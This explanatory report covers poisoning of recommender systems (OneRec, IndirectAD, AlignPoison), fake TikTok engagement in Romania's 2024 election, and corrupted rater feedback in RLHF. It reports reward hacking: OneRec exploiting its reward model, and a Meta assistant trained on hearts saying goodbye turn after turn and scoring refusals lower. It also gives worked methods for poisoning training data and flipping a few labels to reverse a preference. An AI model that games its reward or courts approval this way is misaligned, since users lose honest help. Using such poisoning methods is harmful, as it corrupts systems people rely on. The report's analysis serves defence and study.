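Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose apps have 400 million daily users, has published a detailed account of how it does this. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes OneRec, a single model that does the work of an older chain of models, which fetched candidate videos and then ranked them in stages. Each video has a three-symbol code, and OneRec recommends a video by generating its code, much as a chatbot generates words. When the report came out, OneRec handled about a quarter of Kuaishou's recommendation requests.

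### How Kuaishou turns watching into reward

OneRec first learns to predict the next video in people's viewing histories. That alone would teach it to imitate the older system that chose those videos, so Kuaishou's engineers add reinforcement learning. The original OneRec gets its rewards from a reward model trained on users' behaviour. Parts of this model each predict one kind of behaviour, such as a click, a like or a long view, and a final layer combines the predictions into a single preference score. OneRec picks 512 videos for each user in a random 1% sample, the reward model scores them, and training makes OneRec more likely to pick the ones that scored above average.

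In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, people spent 0.54% more time in the Kuaishou app and 1.24% more in its sister app, Kuaishou Lite. Reinforcement learning contributed only part of this. Using the preference score as a reward in OneRec made a difference of 0.26% in Kuaishou and 0.22% in Kuaishou Lite. The engineers regard even 0.1% as statistically significant at this scale.

A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit them. In one experiment, OneRec's engineers used a predicted viewing rate as the reward and changed which policy generated the training examples. The predicted rate rose by 5.6%, but time spent in the app rose by only 0.04%. The engineers attributed this to "slight reward hacking". OneRec also tended to show more clips from content farms, which repackage other people's videos. Whenever the share of such clips exceeded a set limit, the engineers multiplied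 their reward by a factor below 1. This reduced the clips' exposure by 9.59%.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that takes its rewards from real playing time. Since raw playing time would favour long videos, the system compares each view with the same user's earlier views of videos of similar length:

$$q = \frac{\text{earlier views that lasted no longer than this one}}{\text{all earlier views of videos of similar length}}$$

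Suppose someone has watched 20 videos that were between 32 and 64 seconds long. They now watch 45 seconds of a 50-second video. That is at least as long as they spent on 17 of the 20 earlier videos, so q = 17/20 = 0.85. A view counts as +1 if its score is in the top quarter of the current training batch, −1 if the user gave explicit negative feedback, such as pressing "dislike", and 0 otherwise.

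OneRec-V2 increased time spent in the two apps by a further 0.467% and 0.741%, but it also had a redesigned model, and little of the gain seems to come from the new reward. When the engineers tested both kinds of reward on the redesigned model, real feedback beat the reward model by only 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points.

The engineers argue that real feedback avoids reward hacking because it directly reflects what users prefer. Using it removes the reward model's errors, but playing time is only a rough guide to satisfaction. Their argument also assumes that the users are real. In the original OneRec, a false view affects rewards only by changing the reward model's predictions, whereas in OneRec-V2 it produces a reward directly. Neither report includes a test with fake accounts, so it is unclear how much easier this makes an attack.

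The new reward offers some protection because no view can count for more than +1, however long it lasts. This rules out attacks on bandits that need only a few enormous changes, so an attacker needs many false views instead. Ranking each view within the user's own history offers less protection. It corrects for genuine differences in viewing habits, but an account whose whole history is false has no genuine views for comparison.

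### How few false clicks are enough

Consider a much simpler system that recommends whichever of two items has the higher click rate. Real users click item A 10% of the time and item B 8% of the time. An attacker's fake users always click B, and they make up a share *f* of its views. B's measured click rate is then

$$0.08\,(1-f) + f = 0.08 + 0.92f$$

B's measured click rate exceeds 10% once *f*, the fake share of its views, is above 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. If B has had 1,000 real views and 80 real clicks, 23 fake views that each include a click are enough, because 103 clicks in 1,023 views is 10.07%.

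The fake users could also view A without clicking. If they make up the same share *f* of A's views as of B's, A's measured rate falls to 0.10(1 − *f*), and B overtakes it when *f* reaches 0.02/1.02, or about 2.0%. These extra views hardly help the attacker. If the fake users viewed only A, they would have to make up 20% of its views. When click rates are low, an extra click changes the average much more than an extra non-click does, so promoting an item takes a much smaller share of fake views than suppressing its rival.

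The number of false clicks the attacker needs grows with the number of real views. With a million real views of B, it is about 22,000.

Rarer actions are easier to distort. In one test of OneRec, a ranking model estimated that a user had about a 4% chance of liking a video and about a 2% chance of following its creator. If 2% of a video's views came from fake accounts that always followed the creator, the measured follow rate would roughly double.

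### From hand-made profiles to a handful of accounts

Real recommenders are harder to fool than this because they estimate what each user will like. Many use collaborative filtering, which recommends things that people with similar histories have liked. A fake account therefore has to resemble the group of users it is meant to influence.

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) traces the early methods to work by Lam and Riedl in 2004. In a random attack, each fake profile gives the target item a high rating and rates other items at random. An average attack gives the other items ratings close to their real averages, which makes the profile look more genuine. The later bandwagon attack fills fake profiles with popular items, so that the profiles overlap with the histories of as many real users as possible.

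These attacks required little more than average ratings or a list of bestsellers. They also followed fixed patterns, so defenders who knew a pattern could detect them. Wang and colleagues divide the defences into filters that remove suspicious data before training and training methods that limit the damage from whatever the filters miss.

Attackers then turned to optimisation, training their own copy of a recommender and adjusting the fake profiles until the attack worked well on it. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks still typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. Its own attack aims to work with 0.05%, or 500 accounts.

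IndirectAD promotes a target item by using a second item, called the trigger. The target may have little to do with what a group of users likes, which makes it hard to promote to them directly. The attacker therefore finds a trigger that is easier to promote to that group and creates fake profiles containing both items. Because the recommender learns from which items occur together, promoting the trigger also helps promote the target. The attacker does not know the recommender's algorithm and cannot change other users' data, but has part of the platform's data or similar public data.

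Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD on four public datasets: Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, Steam games and MovieLens films. They measured the share of targeted users whose top 20 recommendations included the target item. For books, 0.05% meant five fake accounts. These raised the share from zero to between 0.10% and 0.48%, depending on which of three recommenders they attacked, while an earlier attack with five accounts had no effect. With ten accounts, IndirectAD raised the share to between 0.76% and 1.14%.

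These percentages represent few people. The figures for books are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests a target group of about 1,050 people. Between one and five of them would have seen the item in the five-account tests. For films, the share rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points with a single fake account, but this could be chance, because the results without an attack differed by 0.2 to 0.6 points between two sets of runs.

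The attack also works best on people with similar tastes. When the researchers targeted a random third of the book buyers, five fake accounts reached 0.01% to 0.02% of them on two recommenders and 0.33% on the third. The experiments are good evidence that an attack can work when fake accounts make up far less than 1% of users, but they provide little evidence that it can reach a mass audience. Mao and colleagues warn against assuming that it would work as well on a large commercial platform, which would also have ways of detecting bots and fraud.

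They tried two detectors on the fake profiles and scored each by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5. A detector from 2015, which spreads suspicion through the network of users and items, never scored above 0.22, which means it consistently rated the fake profiles as less suspicious than the genuine ones. A defender who noticed this could reverse the ranking and score at least 0.78.

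The other detector checks how often the items in a profile occur together across the whole dataset. It scored 0.72 against ten fake accounts and 0.67 against five. When only three of the ten profiles contained both the trigger and the target, its score fell to 0.61, but the attack also reached fewer users, 0.40% instead of 0.74%.

### Attacks on recommenders that generate item codes

The IndirectAD experiments used older recommenders that score every item for each user. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that generate item codes, as OneRec does. The attacker wants the model to recommend the target item to users who have just interacted with a popular trigger item.

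In one example, the trigger was a digital caliper and the target was a metal clamp. For one shopper's history ending with the caliper, the clean model did not include the clamp in its top 50 suggestions. After training on data in which 0.5% of the histories were fake, the model ranked the clamp first.

The attacker can add fake histories, see the catalogue, and submit any history to the recommender to see what it suggests, but cannot see the inside of the model, the item codes or real users' histories. Each fake history contains a few ordinary items, then the trigger, then the target. AlignPoison chooses ordinary items that the recommender often suggests and that already tend to lead to the trigger.

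The researchers used Amazon industrial supplies, Amazon office supplies, and a set of short videos called MicroLens. They chose targets from the least popular fifth of the items and triggers from the 20 most popular. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in how often the target appeared in the top ten for test histories that ended with the trigger. Each cell gives the result with 0.5% fake histories, then with 1%.

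| Content of the fake histories | Industrial | Office | MicroLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, then the target | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.3 |
| Random items, the trigger, then the target | 19.9 / 43.3 | 15.0 / 33.5 | 11.3 / 9.8 |
| AlignPoison's choice of items, the trigger, then the target | 36.7 / 52.4 | 21.5 / 33.9 | 23.2 / 23.0 |

Repeating the target had almost no effect unless the target came straight after the trigger. This is probably because people go on from a popular item to many different things, so no single item follows it very often and a few repetitions can put the target among the ten most likely next items. On the two Amazon datasets, choosing the other items carefully helped more with 0.5% fake histories than with 1%. At 1%, random items worked almost as well on office supplies. On MicroLens, the careful choice added 12 to 13 points at both levels.

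Zhang, Duan and their co-authors also tried the older bandwagon attack without a trigger. With 0.5% fake histories, it raised the target's appearances in the top ten by 9.5 points on the industrial supplies dataset but had little effect on the other datasets.

An operator who monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss AlignPoison. For users who had not just interacted with a trigger, recommendations stayed about as accurate as before on the Amazon data and became slightly less accurate on MicroLens. The researchers did not study defences systematically, but they did try the 2015 detector, set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine users. It caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake users, about as many as flagging users at random would.

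The attack might be much harder on a large service. Each dataset had fewer than 40,000 training records, so 0.5% of them is at most about 200. The original OneRec trained on about 18 billion samples a day, and 0.5% of that is 90 million a day. An attacker interested in a single trigger might need a much smaller share, but the experiments did not test this. Ordinary apps also don't let people submit an invented history and see the resulting recommendations.

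### What carries over to reinforcement learning

IndirectAD tests only supervised recommenders, which learn to reproduce users' recorded choices and receive no rewards. The AlignPoison models are trained with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning, but the attacker adds false histories and does not directly change any rewards. The model that put the clamp first had completed both stages, so reinforcement learning did not remove the false association. The experiments do not show whether reinforcement learning strengthened or weakened the association.

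The results are most relevant to OneRec's supervised training, because OneRec also learns from viewing histories, including during reinforcement learning. False histories could therefore create false associations in OneRec too. The percentages do not apply to OneRec, because they depend on the model, the size of the dataset and the number of competing items.

Fake users face an extra obstacle when they try to manipulate rewards. In both sets of experiments, the attacker can put any item into a fake history, but OneRec-V2 computes its rewards from videos that the service has already recommended to an account. A fake account may therefore have to wait a long time before it can reward an obscure video. This obstacle is smaller for more popular videos.

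How far a false reward spreads also depends on whether the recommender plans ahead. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) points out that OneRec learns to agree with its reward model, not to maximise long-term reward. In effect, it treats each recommendation as a separate bandit problem. A false reward for one video therefore gives no credit to the videos that came before it, although it can affect videos with similar codes.

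Matveev and colleagues, mainly at the Russian internet company VK, instead treat a music-listening session as a decision process. A like earns a reward of 1 and listening to a whole track earns 0.1, so one false like would count as much as ten complete listens. False feedback in such a system would also promote the tracks that led up to the target. With the discount factor of 0.9, a false like for the fourth track would add 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the return credited to the first, before a correction for data collected under an older policy.

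### When a few negative signals dominate

In the click-rate example, promoting an item was much easier than suppressing one. Negative feedback could be more powerful in a system like OneRec because of how common reinforcement learning methods handle it. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), including several Kuaishou researchers, analyse the problem mathematically in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*.

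These methods compare the current policy with a slightly older copy. If the older policy chose an item with probability 1% and the current one chooses it with probability 30%, the ratio is 30. GRPO, a widely used method, stops reinforcing a good item once this ratio passes a limit, which was 1.2 in the experiments. It has no such limit for bad items, so a negative signal about this item would have 30 times the effect it would have at a ratio of 1. A few negative samples can therefore dominate training.

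The researchers trained recommenders on three Amazon datasets. They define collapse as the share of correct predictions in the top ten falling by more than two percentage points from its best level. With one of the two models they tried, GRPO collapsed on all three datasets. Their alternative, GBPO, remained stable on all three. It limits the size of both positive and negative updates, and shrinks the negative ones as an item becomes unlikely. OneRec-V2 uses a version of GBPO.

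These experiments had no attacker. The rewards came from a fixed reward model, which marked the top 5 of every 32 candidates as good and the rest as bad. The idea that hostile users could exploit the same weakness is only an inference. In OneRec-V2, negative rewards come only from explicit feedback such as dislikes. If few honest viewers give such feedback, a coordinated group could supply most of the negative feedback about a video. Under a method like GRPO, some of that feedback might have a very large effect, particularly if the video had recently become much more likely to appear. GBPO would limit the effect of each false dislike, but it wouldn't limit how many the group could submit.

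### How false rewards change what real users can click

A recommender learns from how people respond to its recommendations, and people can't click on items they never saw. False rewards that change its recommendations can therefore also change the honest data it collects afterwards.

Kuaishou has good reason to train on the results of its own recommendations. Once OneRec was serving 25% of traffic, engineers tested two ways of training OneRec-V2, one using only videos chosen by the older system and the other also using videos chosen by OneRec. On the main app, adding OneRec's choices turned a 0.9% fall in the number of videos viewed into a 0.7% rise, and a 5.0% fall in comments into a 6.4% rise. These results come from ordinary traffic rather than an attack, but the click-rate example gives an idea of what false feedback could do.

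Suppose the system shows whichever item did better yesterday to 900 of every 1,000 real visitors and the other item to the remaining 100. A is ahead, so B gets 100 real views and 8 real clicks a day. Three fake clicks raise B's rate to 11/103, or 10.7%, which puts it in the lead. The next day B gets 900 real views and 72 real clicks. Another three fake clicks bring its rate to only 8.3%, and A returns to first place. To keep B ahead, the attacker now needs 21 fake clicks a day. Fake clicks that promote an item also lead the system to show it to more real users, whose behaviour helps to correct the error.

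False criticism can last longer than false praise because it can stop the system from collecting the honest feedback that would correct it. For example, a new item with a true click rate of 10% might have 2 clicks from 20 views. Six fake views without a click lower its measured rate to 2/26, or 7.7%. If the system then prefers a rival with a rate of 8% and stops showing the new item, no honest user can click on it and the estimate stays at 7.7%. Occasionally showing neglected items would correct the estimate, but slowly.

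New videos are the most vulnerable because they have few honest views, and OneRec-V2 may give them even fewer. In a test where it handled every request from 1% of traffic, new videos got 44.7% fewer views on Kuaishou and 36.7% fewer on Kuaishou Lite than with the original OneRec, which the engineers call a critical challenge. The test compared the whole systems, so it does not show that the feedback loop caused the drop.

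OneRec-V2's reward also makes a general decline hard to see, because it rates views only against one another. If false feedback made everyone's recommendations worse, the top quarter of views would still count as positive, and users' histories would gradually fill with worse videos to compare against. The engineers would need another measure, such as time spent in the app, to notice the decline.

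## Fake engagement in Romania's 2024 presidential election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. Four weeks earlier, polls had put him below 1%. He had declared no campaign budget and had campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, which had about 9 million users in a country of 19 million. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, concludes in *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) that his sudden visibility seems to have come from a coordinated effort to manipulate TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

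Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence papers about the online campaign, and on 6 December the court unanimously annulled the whole election (Constitutional Court of Romania, 2024).

Fake engagement certainly occurred, and it probably affected what TikTok recommended, although the public evidence isn't enough to measure by how much. The evidence that it decided the election result is weak.

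### Thousands of fake accounts, removed after the vote

According to the intelligence papers that VIGINUM cites, nearly 25,000 pro-Georgescu accounts became unusually active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 but did very little until 11 November 2024. The accounts connected from separate internet addresses, which made it hard to link them to one another.

In November, TikTok (2024) reported finding no evidence of a covert influence operation around the presidential election, but in updates from 6 December onwards, TikTok (2024) disclosed several such operations. The table lists those that promoted a candidate or party.

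| Accounts | Whom they promoted | Run from | When TikTok acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | Georgescu | Romania | Late November |
| 12 | Mircea Geoană, an independent candidate | Romania | Late November |
| 21 | Nicolae Ciucă and the liberal party PNL | Romania | By 17 December |
| 68 | Iurie Ciocan and the Social Democratic Party | Moldova | By 17 December |
| 27,217 | The nationalist party AUR and, to a smaller extent, Georgescu | Turkey | 4,453 accounts by 17 December, the rest by 30 December |

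The accounts in the largest network had about three followers each, so hardly anyone would have seen a video they posted, and they wrote comments instead. TikTok concluded that someone had paid a seller of fake engagement for the comments, but it did not know who the buyer was.

TikTok removed this network only after the vote, too late to limit its influence on the first round. TikTok does not say when the accounts were commenting, and this can't be inferred from the removal dates. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) describes the best clue, which is the Romanian prosecutors' case. They allege that more than 20,000 accounts, created in 2022 and 2023, posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu, or about 100 each. According to leaked documents, the computers controlling these accounts were in Turkey. These may well be the accounts TikTok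 removed, but TikTok found that the network it removed mainly promoted AUR, and Romania was also holding parliamentary elections at the time.

Prosecutors describe the 25,000 accounts that became active two weeks before the vote as a separate network from the 27,217 accounts TikTok reported. Although the totals are similar, TikTok's report does not confirm the intelligence service's claim that the 25,000 accounts suddenly became active.

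Fake engagement was also cheap. As a test, Šlerka's newsroom, Investigace.cz, ordered 1,000 likes for a cat video from a website that prosecutors had linked to the campaign. The likes arrived within ten minutes and cost less than three euros. TikTok said it blocked nearly 45 million fake likes in Romania between September and early December 2024 and removed another 7 million, but those figures cover all content, not just political content.

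It is still unclear who organised the campaign. According to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, the declassified papers suggest a "state actor" but do not directly accuse Russia. In October 2025, Romania's new president, Nicușor Dan, said investigators had traced the interference to Russia but did not know who had designed the strategy, according to Weinglass's Bloomberg investigation, *Did Romania's "King of TikTok" Really Sway a Presidential Election?* (2026).

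### Real people with instructions

Many of the people promoting Georgescu were genuine users. Organisers on Telegram and Discord gave volunteers ready-made videos and told them to re-edit each one so that TikTok would treat it as original. They also told volunteers to leave favourable comments under popular posts, including those of rival candidates. VIGINUM reports that TikTok described this to the Romanian authorities as the work of coordinated volunteers. A filter that looks for fake accounts would miss these users, and a democracy may not want to silence citizens who organise to support a politician.

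Influencers gave the commenters a much larger audience. Around 130 influencers, with about 8 million followers in total, accepted money to post videos encouraging people to vote. An account with 20,000 followers received roughly 78 euros. The videos described an ideal candidate without naming one, and coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. According to Romania's interior ministry, the campaign's videos and hashtags reached ninth place in TikTok's worldwide trends.

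Some of these influencers may have believed they were working for his opponents. Šlerka reports that a public relations agency commissioned the campaign for PNL, and that someone changed its hashtags before the influencers used them. The agency has filed a criminal complaint against an unknown perpetrator. FameUp, the marketplace that connected the agency with the influencers, denies promoting any candidate.

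A cryptocurrency trader named Bogdan Peșchir also sent TikTok gifts, which recipients can exchange for cash. In the month before the vote, he gave at least $381,000 to influencers who supported Georgescu. Prosecutors accuse him of bribing voters, which he denies. Police told Bloomberg in early 2026 that they were still investigating. If he did buy votes directly, those votes would not have resulted from TikTok's recommendations.

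### Did TikTok recommend Georgescu more?

TikTok's main feed, "For You", chooses videos for each user. The more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), gives watching and liking as examples of the signals the feed uses. These descriptions don't include how much a comment counts, which matters here because the largest known network mostly posted comments.

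Georgescu's visibility rose sharply. VIGINUM found that his follower count and views tripled between 10 and 24 November, and that one hashtag with his name received 73.2 million views in a week. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) reports that a network of Telegram channels helped him reach 1.4 billion total views. His account received more engagement in November than in October, despite posting 29% fewer videos.

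However, some of the most striking figures include the days after his victory. His followers rose 27-fold in November, from about 20,000 to more than 540,000. If they only tripled in the two weeks before the vote, most of the growth must have come at other times, and his sudden fame after winning is the obvious explanation.

A survey by the polling company Survation for the campaign group Global Witness offers more direct evidence about recommendations. Of the TikTok users surveyed, all aged 18 to 35, 73% remembered seeing content about Georgescu often or very often before the vote. They saw it whether or not they followed him. This is consistent with manipulation, but TikTok also recommends plenty of political content from accounts that people don't follow. EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026) describes how the Romanian digital rights group ApTI showed this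 during the 2025 election, using new accounts that never liked or shared anything. During the legal ban on campaigning just before the vote, 80% of the posts that TikTok showed to an account registered as a minor were political.

Rapid growth could also come from volunteers, paid influencers and people who liked the videos. VIGINUM believes that mass commenting helped push Georgescu into people's feeds, but it bases its description mainly on other organisations' analyses. Šlerka points out that neither the court's ruling nor the intelligence papers address how the campaign affected TikTok's algorithm.

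TikTok accepts that people tried to manipulate the election but rejects the Romanian authorities' account. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the fake networks supported several candidates, so it would be wrong to call Georgescu the only beneficiary. The spokesperson also said that it is impossible to tell from the networks' activity how much each candidate gained. TikTok's list of networks supports the first point. The second is also fair, but TikTok holds the data that could help estimate those gains.

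### Inflated popularity or poisoned training

Even if fake engagement changed what people saw, it may not have changed what TikTok's recommender learned. Suppose a service scores each video by adding the viewer's interest, as predicted by a trained model, to a popularity bonus of 0.01 for every 1,000 comments the video received in the past day.

A campaign video with a predicted interest of 0.30 and 1,000 comments scores 0.31, while a rival video with a predicted interest of 0.33 and 2,000 comments scores 0.35. If fake accounts add 5,000 comments to the campaign video, its score rises to 0.36 and it moves ahead. A day after the comments stop, its score returns to 0.31. The model's predicted interest stays at 0.30 throughout. This is closer to a test-time attack than to reward poisoning, because the attacker changes only the inputs to a trained system.

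Fake engagement would poison the reward only if the service also trained its model on the fake accounts' behaviour. The model might then predict an interest of 0.36 for real viewers whose histories resemble the fake accounts'. Deleting the accounts would immediately remove their comments from the popularity count, but the model would keep its inflated prediction until engineers retrained it on clean data or enough honest feedback outweighed the false examples.

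A large service may well use engagement in both ways, and inflated popularity can also change training indirectly. When fake comments push a video into more feeds, real people watch it, and their reactions become genuine rewards. If they dislike it, their feedback corrects the system, as in the earlier example where extra honest views exposed the weaker item. If they like it, their honest feedback continues the promotion that the fake accounts started. Weinglass's conclusion resembles the second case: the fake accounts gave Georgescu a head start, and many of the people he reached then found him persuasive.

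To tell the effects apart, TikTok could rerun its November recommendations without the fake accounts' activity, once with their comments removed from the popularity counts and once with a model retrained without their data. Only TikTok could do this, and its public updates on the election include no such test. A weaker test would be to check whether TikTok kept recommending Georgescu more often after it deleted the fake accounts. His hashtags gained another 1.7 billion views between 6 December 2024 and late January 2025, while TikTok was removing the largest network. But the annulment had made him famous well beyond Romania by then, so those views could have come from genuine curiosity.

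### Did it change the vote?

The timing suggests that the online campaign helped. Georgescu stood at 6.2% in a poll taken between 15 and 20 November and at 10.6in another on 20 and 21 November, then won 22.9% of the vote on 24 November. He had few other ways of reaching voters because he had missed the main television debates. Survation researcher Charlie Buckley also notes that Georgescu became the most popular candidate among surveyed young TikTok users who voted.

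None of this separates the effect of the fake accounts from that of the volunteers, the influencers or the candidate's own message. VIGINUM is confident that manipulation took place, but says that greater online visibility is not enough to explain why people voted for him. It also describes separate operations on Facebook and Instagram, so even the effect of the online campaign may not be due to TikTok alone.

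Voters had their own reasons for wanting an outsider. Šlerka cites a 2024 survey in which up to 90% of Romanians aged 18 to 35 considered politicians dishonest, and thinks Georgescu succeeded mainly by uniting dissatisfied voters. The rerun in May 2025 supports this view. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing, and a Romanian regulator told Bloomberg that TikTok now had twice as many Romanian-speaking moderators and could delete flagged posts within minutes. George Simion, who held similar views and had Georgescu's endorsement, still won 41% in the first round. This shows that there was a large audience for Georgescu's politics, but anger at the annulment may have added to Simion's vote, so the result doesn't show how Georgescu would have done without the fake accounts.

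Simion then lost the final round to Dan by 46.4% to 53.6%, although he had 1.3 million TikTok followers and Dan had 350,000.

The Constitutional Court annulled the election on the grounds that irregularities had distorted the vote, denied candidates equal opportunities and broken the rules on campaign finance. It did not have to decide whether the campaign had changed the result, so the annulment is not a finding that fake engagement won Georgescu the first round.

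### The Commission's investigation and TikTok in 2026

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 because it suspected that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce risks to elections, which the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to do (European Commission, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

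Nearly two years later, the Commission has not announced a finding. In January 2026, it told two Romanian members of the European Parliament that it was still collecting facts, and they called its response "unacceptably slow" (Romania Insider, *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections*, 2026). In October, a Commission spokesman said it was still requesting large amounts of information from TikTok and looking at other elections for evidence (Hodea, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, 2026).

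In November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender in a separate matter, concerning the way the feed keeps showing people more of the same content about mental health or body image. TikTok disputes the finding.

Suspicious engagement has continued on Romanian TikTok. Voinea, Adamescu and Hassan (2026), in *The Government Crisis and Manipulation on TikTok*, examined viral political videos during a government crisis. Between 1 April and 11 May 2026, the videos received 101.9 million views and 68,400 comments, and 52% of the comments were identical messages. Of the 267,799 followers of the accounts behind the videos, 53.1% had never posted a video.

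Neither percentage is a count of fake users, because many real people watch TikTok without posting and real supporters copy slogans. But comment totals were easy to distort, since there was only one comment for about every 1,500 views. At that rate, a video with 150,000 views would have around 100 comments, and 100 fake ones would double the total.

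## Biased and malicious raters

The fake commenters in Romania may have changed only which videos looked popular. Raters have more direct influence on what a system learns, because in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers turn raters' judgements into rewards.

### From comparisons to rewards

It is easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a score, so developers often ask raters for comparisons. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that turns comparisons into numbers. It gives each answer a reward *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference:

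$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the better answer 73% of the votes, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Conversely, if 70% of raters prefer *a*, its reward must be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which calculates *r* from a conversation and an answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains one for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each comparison, training reduces −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher.

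Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It treats the chatbot's own probabilities as rewards:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer *y*, π_ref(y) is that probability before this training, and β is a constant the engineers choose. An answer that has become twice as likely has an implied reward of 0.69β. Training puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the probabilities to fit the raters' choices. This saves a step, but a false label affects the chatbot just as a true one does.

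### Random errors and targeted lies

Suppose a share *p* of raters prefers *a*, and careless clicking then flips a share ε of all labels at random. The share of labels that favour *a* becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With *p* = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.62. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but *a* still has the higher reward. Its lead over an even split is always 1 − 2ε times its original size, so the order stays the same as long as ε is below one half. Developers need more labels to detect a smaller lead, nearly three times as many in this case.

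In an experiment at Meta, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers, and tested reward models on pairs where all three agreed. A model not trained on these judgments picked the agreed winner 66.8% of the time. Training only on unanimous pairs raised that to 70.9%, and training on one randomly chosen label per pair, including disputed pairs, raised it to 71.0%.

An attacker can concentrate false labels on one topic. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, for example, a rare topic might have only 20 honest labels, which favour *a* over *b* by 14 to 6. Ten hostile labels for *b* make the count 14 to 16 and move the fitted reward gap from +0.85 to −0.13, although they are only 0.1% of the dataset. If careless raters flipped 0.1% of the labels at random, they would probably not touch this topic at all. An attacker who can edit stored labels needs only five flips to reverse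 the preference, changing the count from 14 to 6 to 9 to 11.

A real reward model also learns from related topics, so honest labels elsewhere may partly correct the lie. They may also help it spread.

### Why shared bias remains

The formula also shows why more ratings don't correct the honest preference for long answers mentioned earlier. Suppose a short answer is truly better than a long one by 0.2, but raters unknowingly add 0.5 for length. They will choose the long answer with probability σ(0.3), or about 57%. With a hundred labels, the short answer might still get a majority by luck, but collecting a million makes a majority for the long one almost certain.

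In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the error in ratings is systematic. They draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or changed their answers with the wording. In two datasets of people's ratings, they removed the raters who contradicted themselves most. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, whereas random contradictions would have largely cancelled out.

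The shift shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but it doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right. Consistent raters can also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and each will repeat their own answers next month, so checks for consistency can't detect the difference.

### What honest users teach a chatbot

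Ordinary users' ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than contractors', and they come from the people the product is for. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one.

The engineers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive a heart. They combined this Love reward with a helpfulness reward, weighted 0.7, and a safety reward, weighted 0.3. Then they tried three weights for the Love reward and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

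| Weight of the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the assistant learned to say goodbye. When hearts had the highest weight in training, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

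The Love reward model accurately predicted how often real users would give hearts, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the assistant. But hearts are a poor measure of a good answer. The model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since users rarely give hearts to refusals. Han and colleagues tried filtering out such examples, with little benefit. They left these examples in the data, along with hostile feedback, and relied on the safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions.

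Users' written reactions have the same weakness. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in two large collections of real conversations. When they read the conversations, they saw that users tended to praise a chatbot for complying with improper requests.

The Meta team behind the AI characters reached a stricter conclusion. Nie and colleagues call models of user reactions unsuitable for direct optimisation in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

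- Users skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward favours wordy answers over useful questions.
- They also give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
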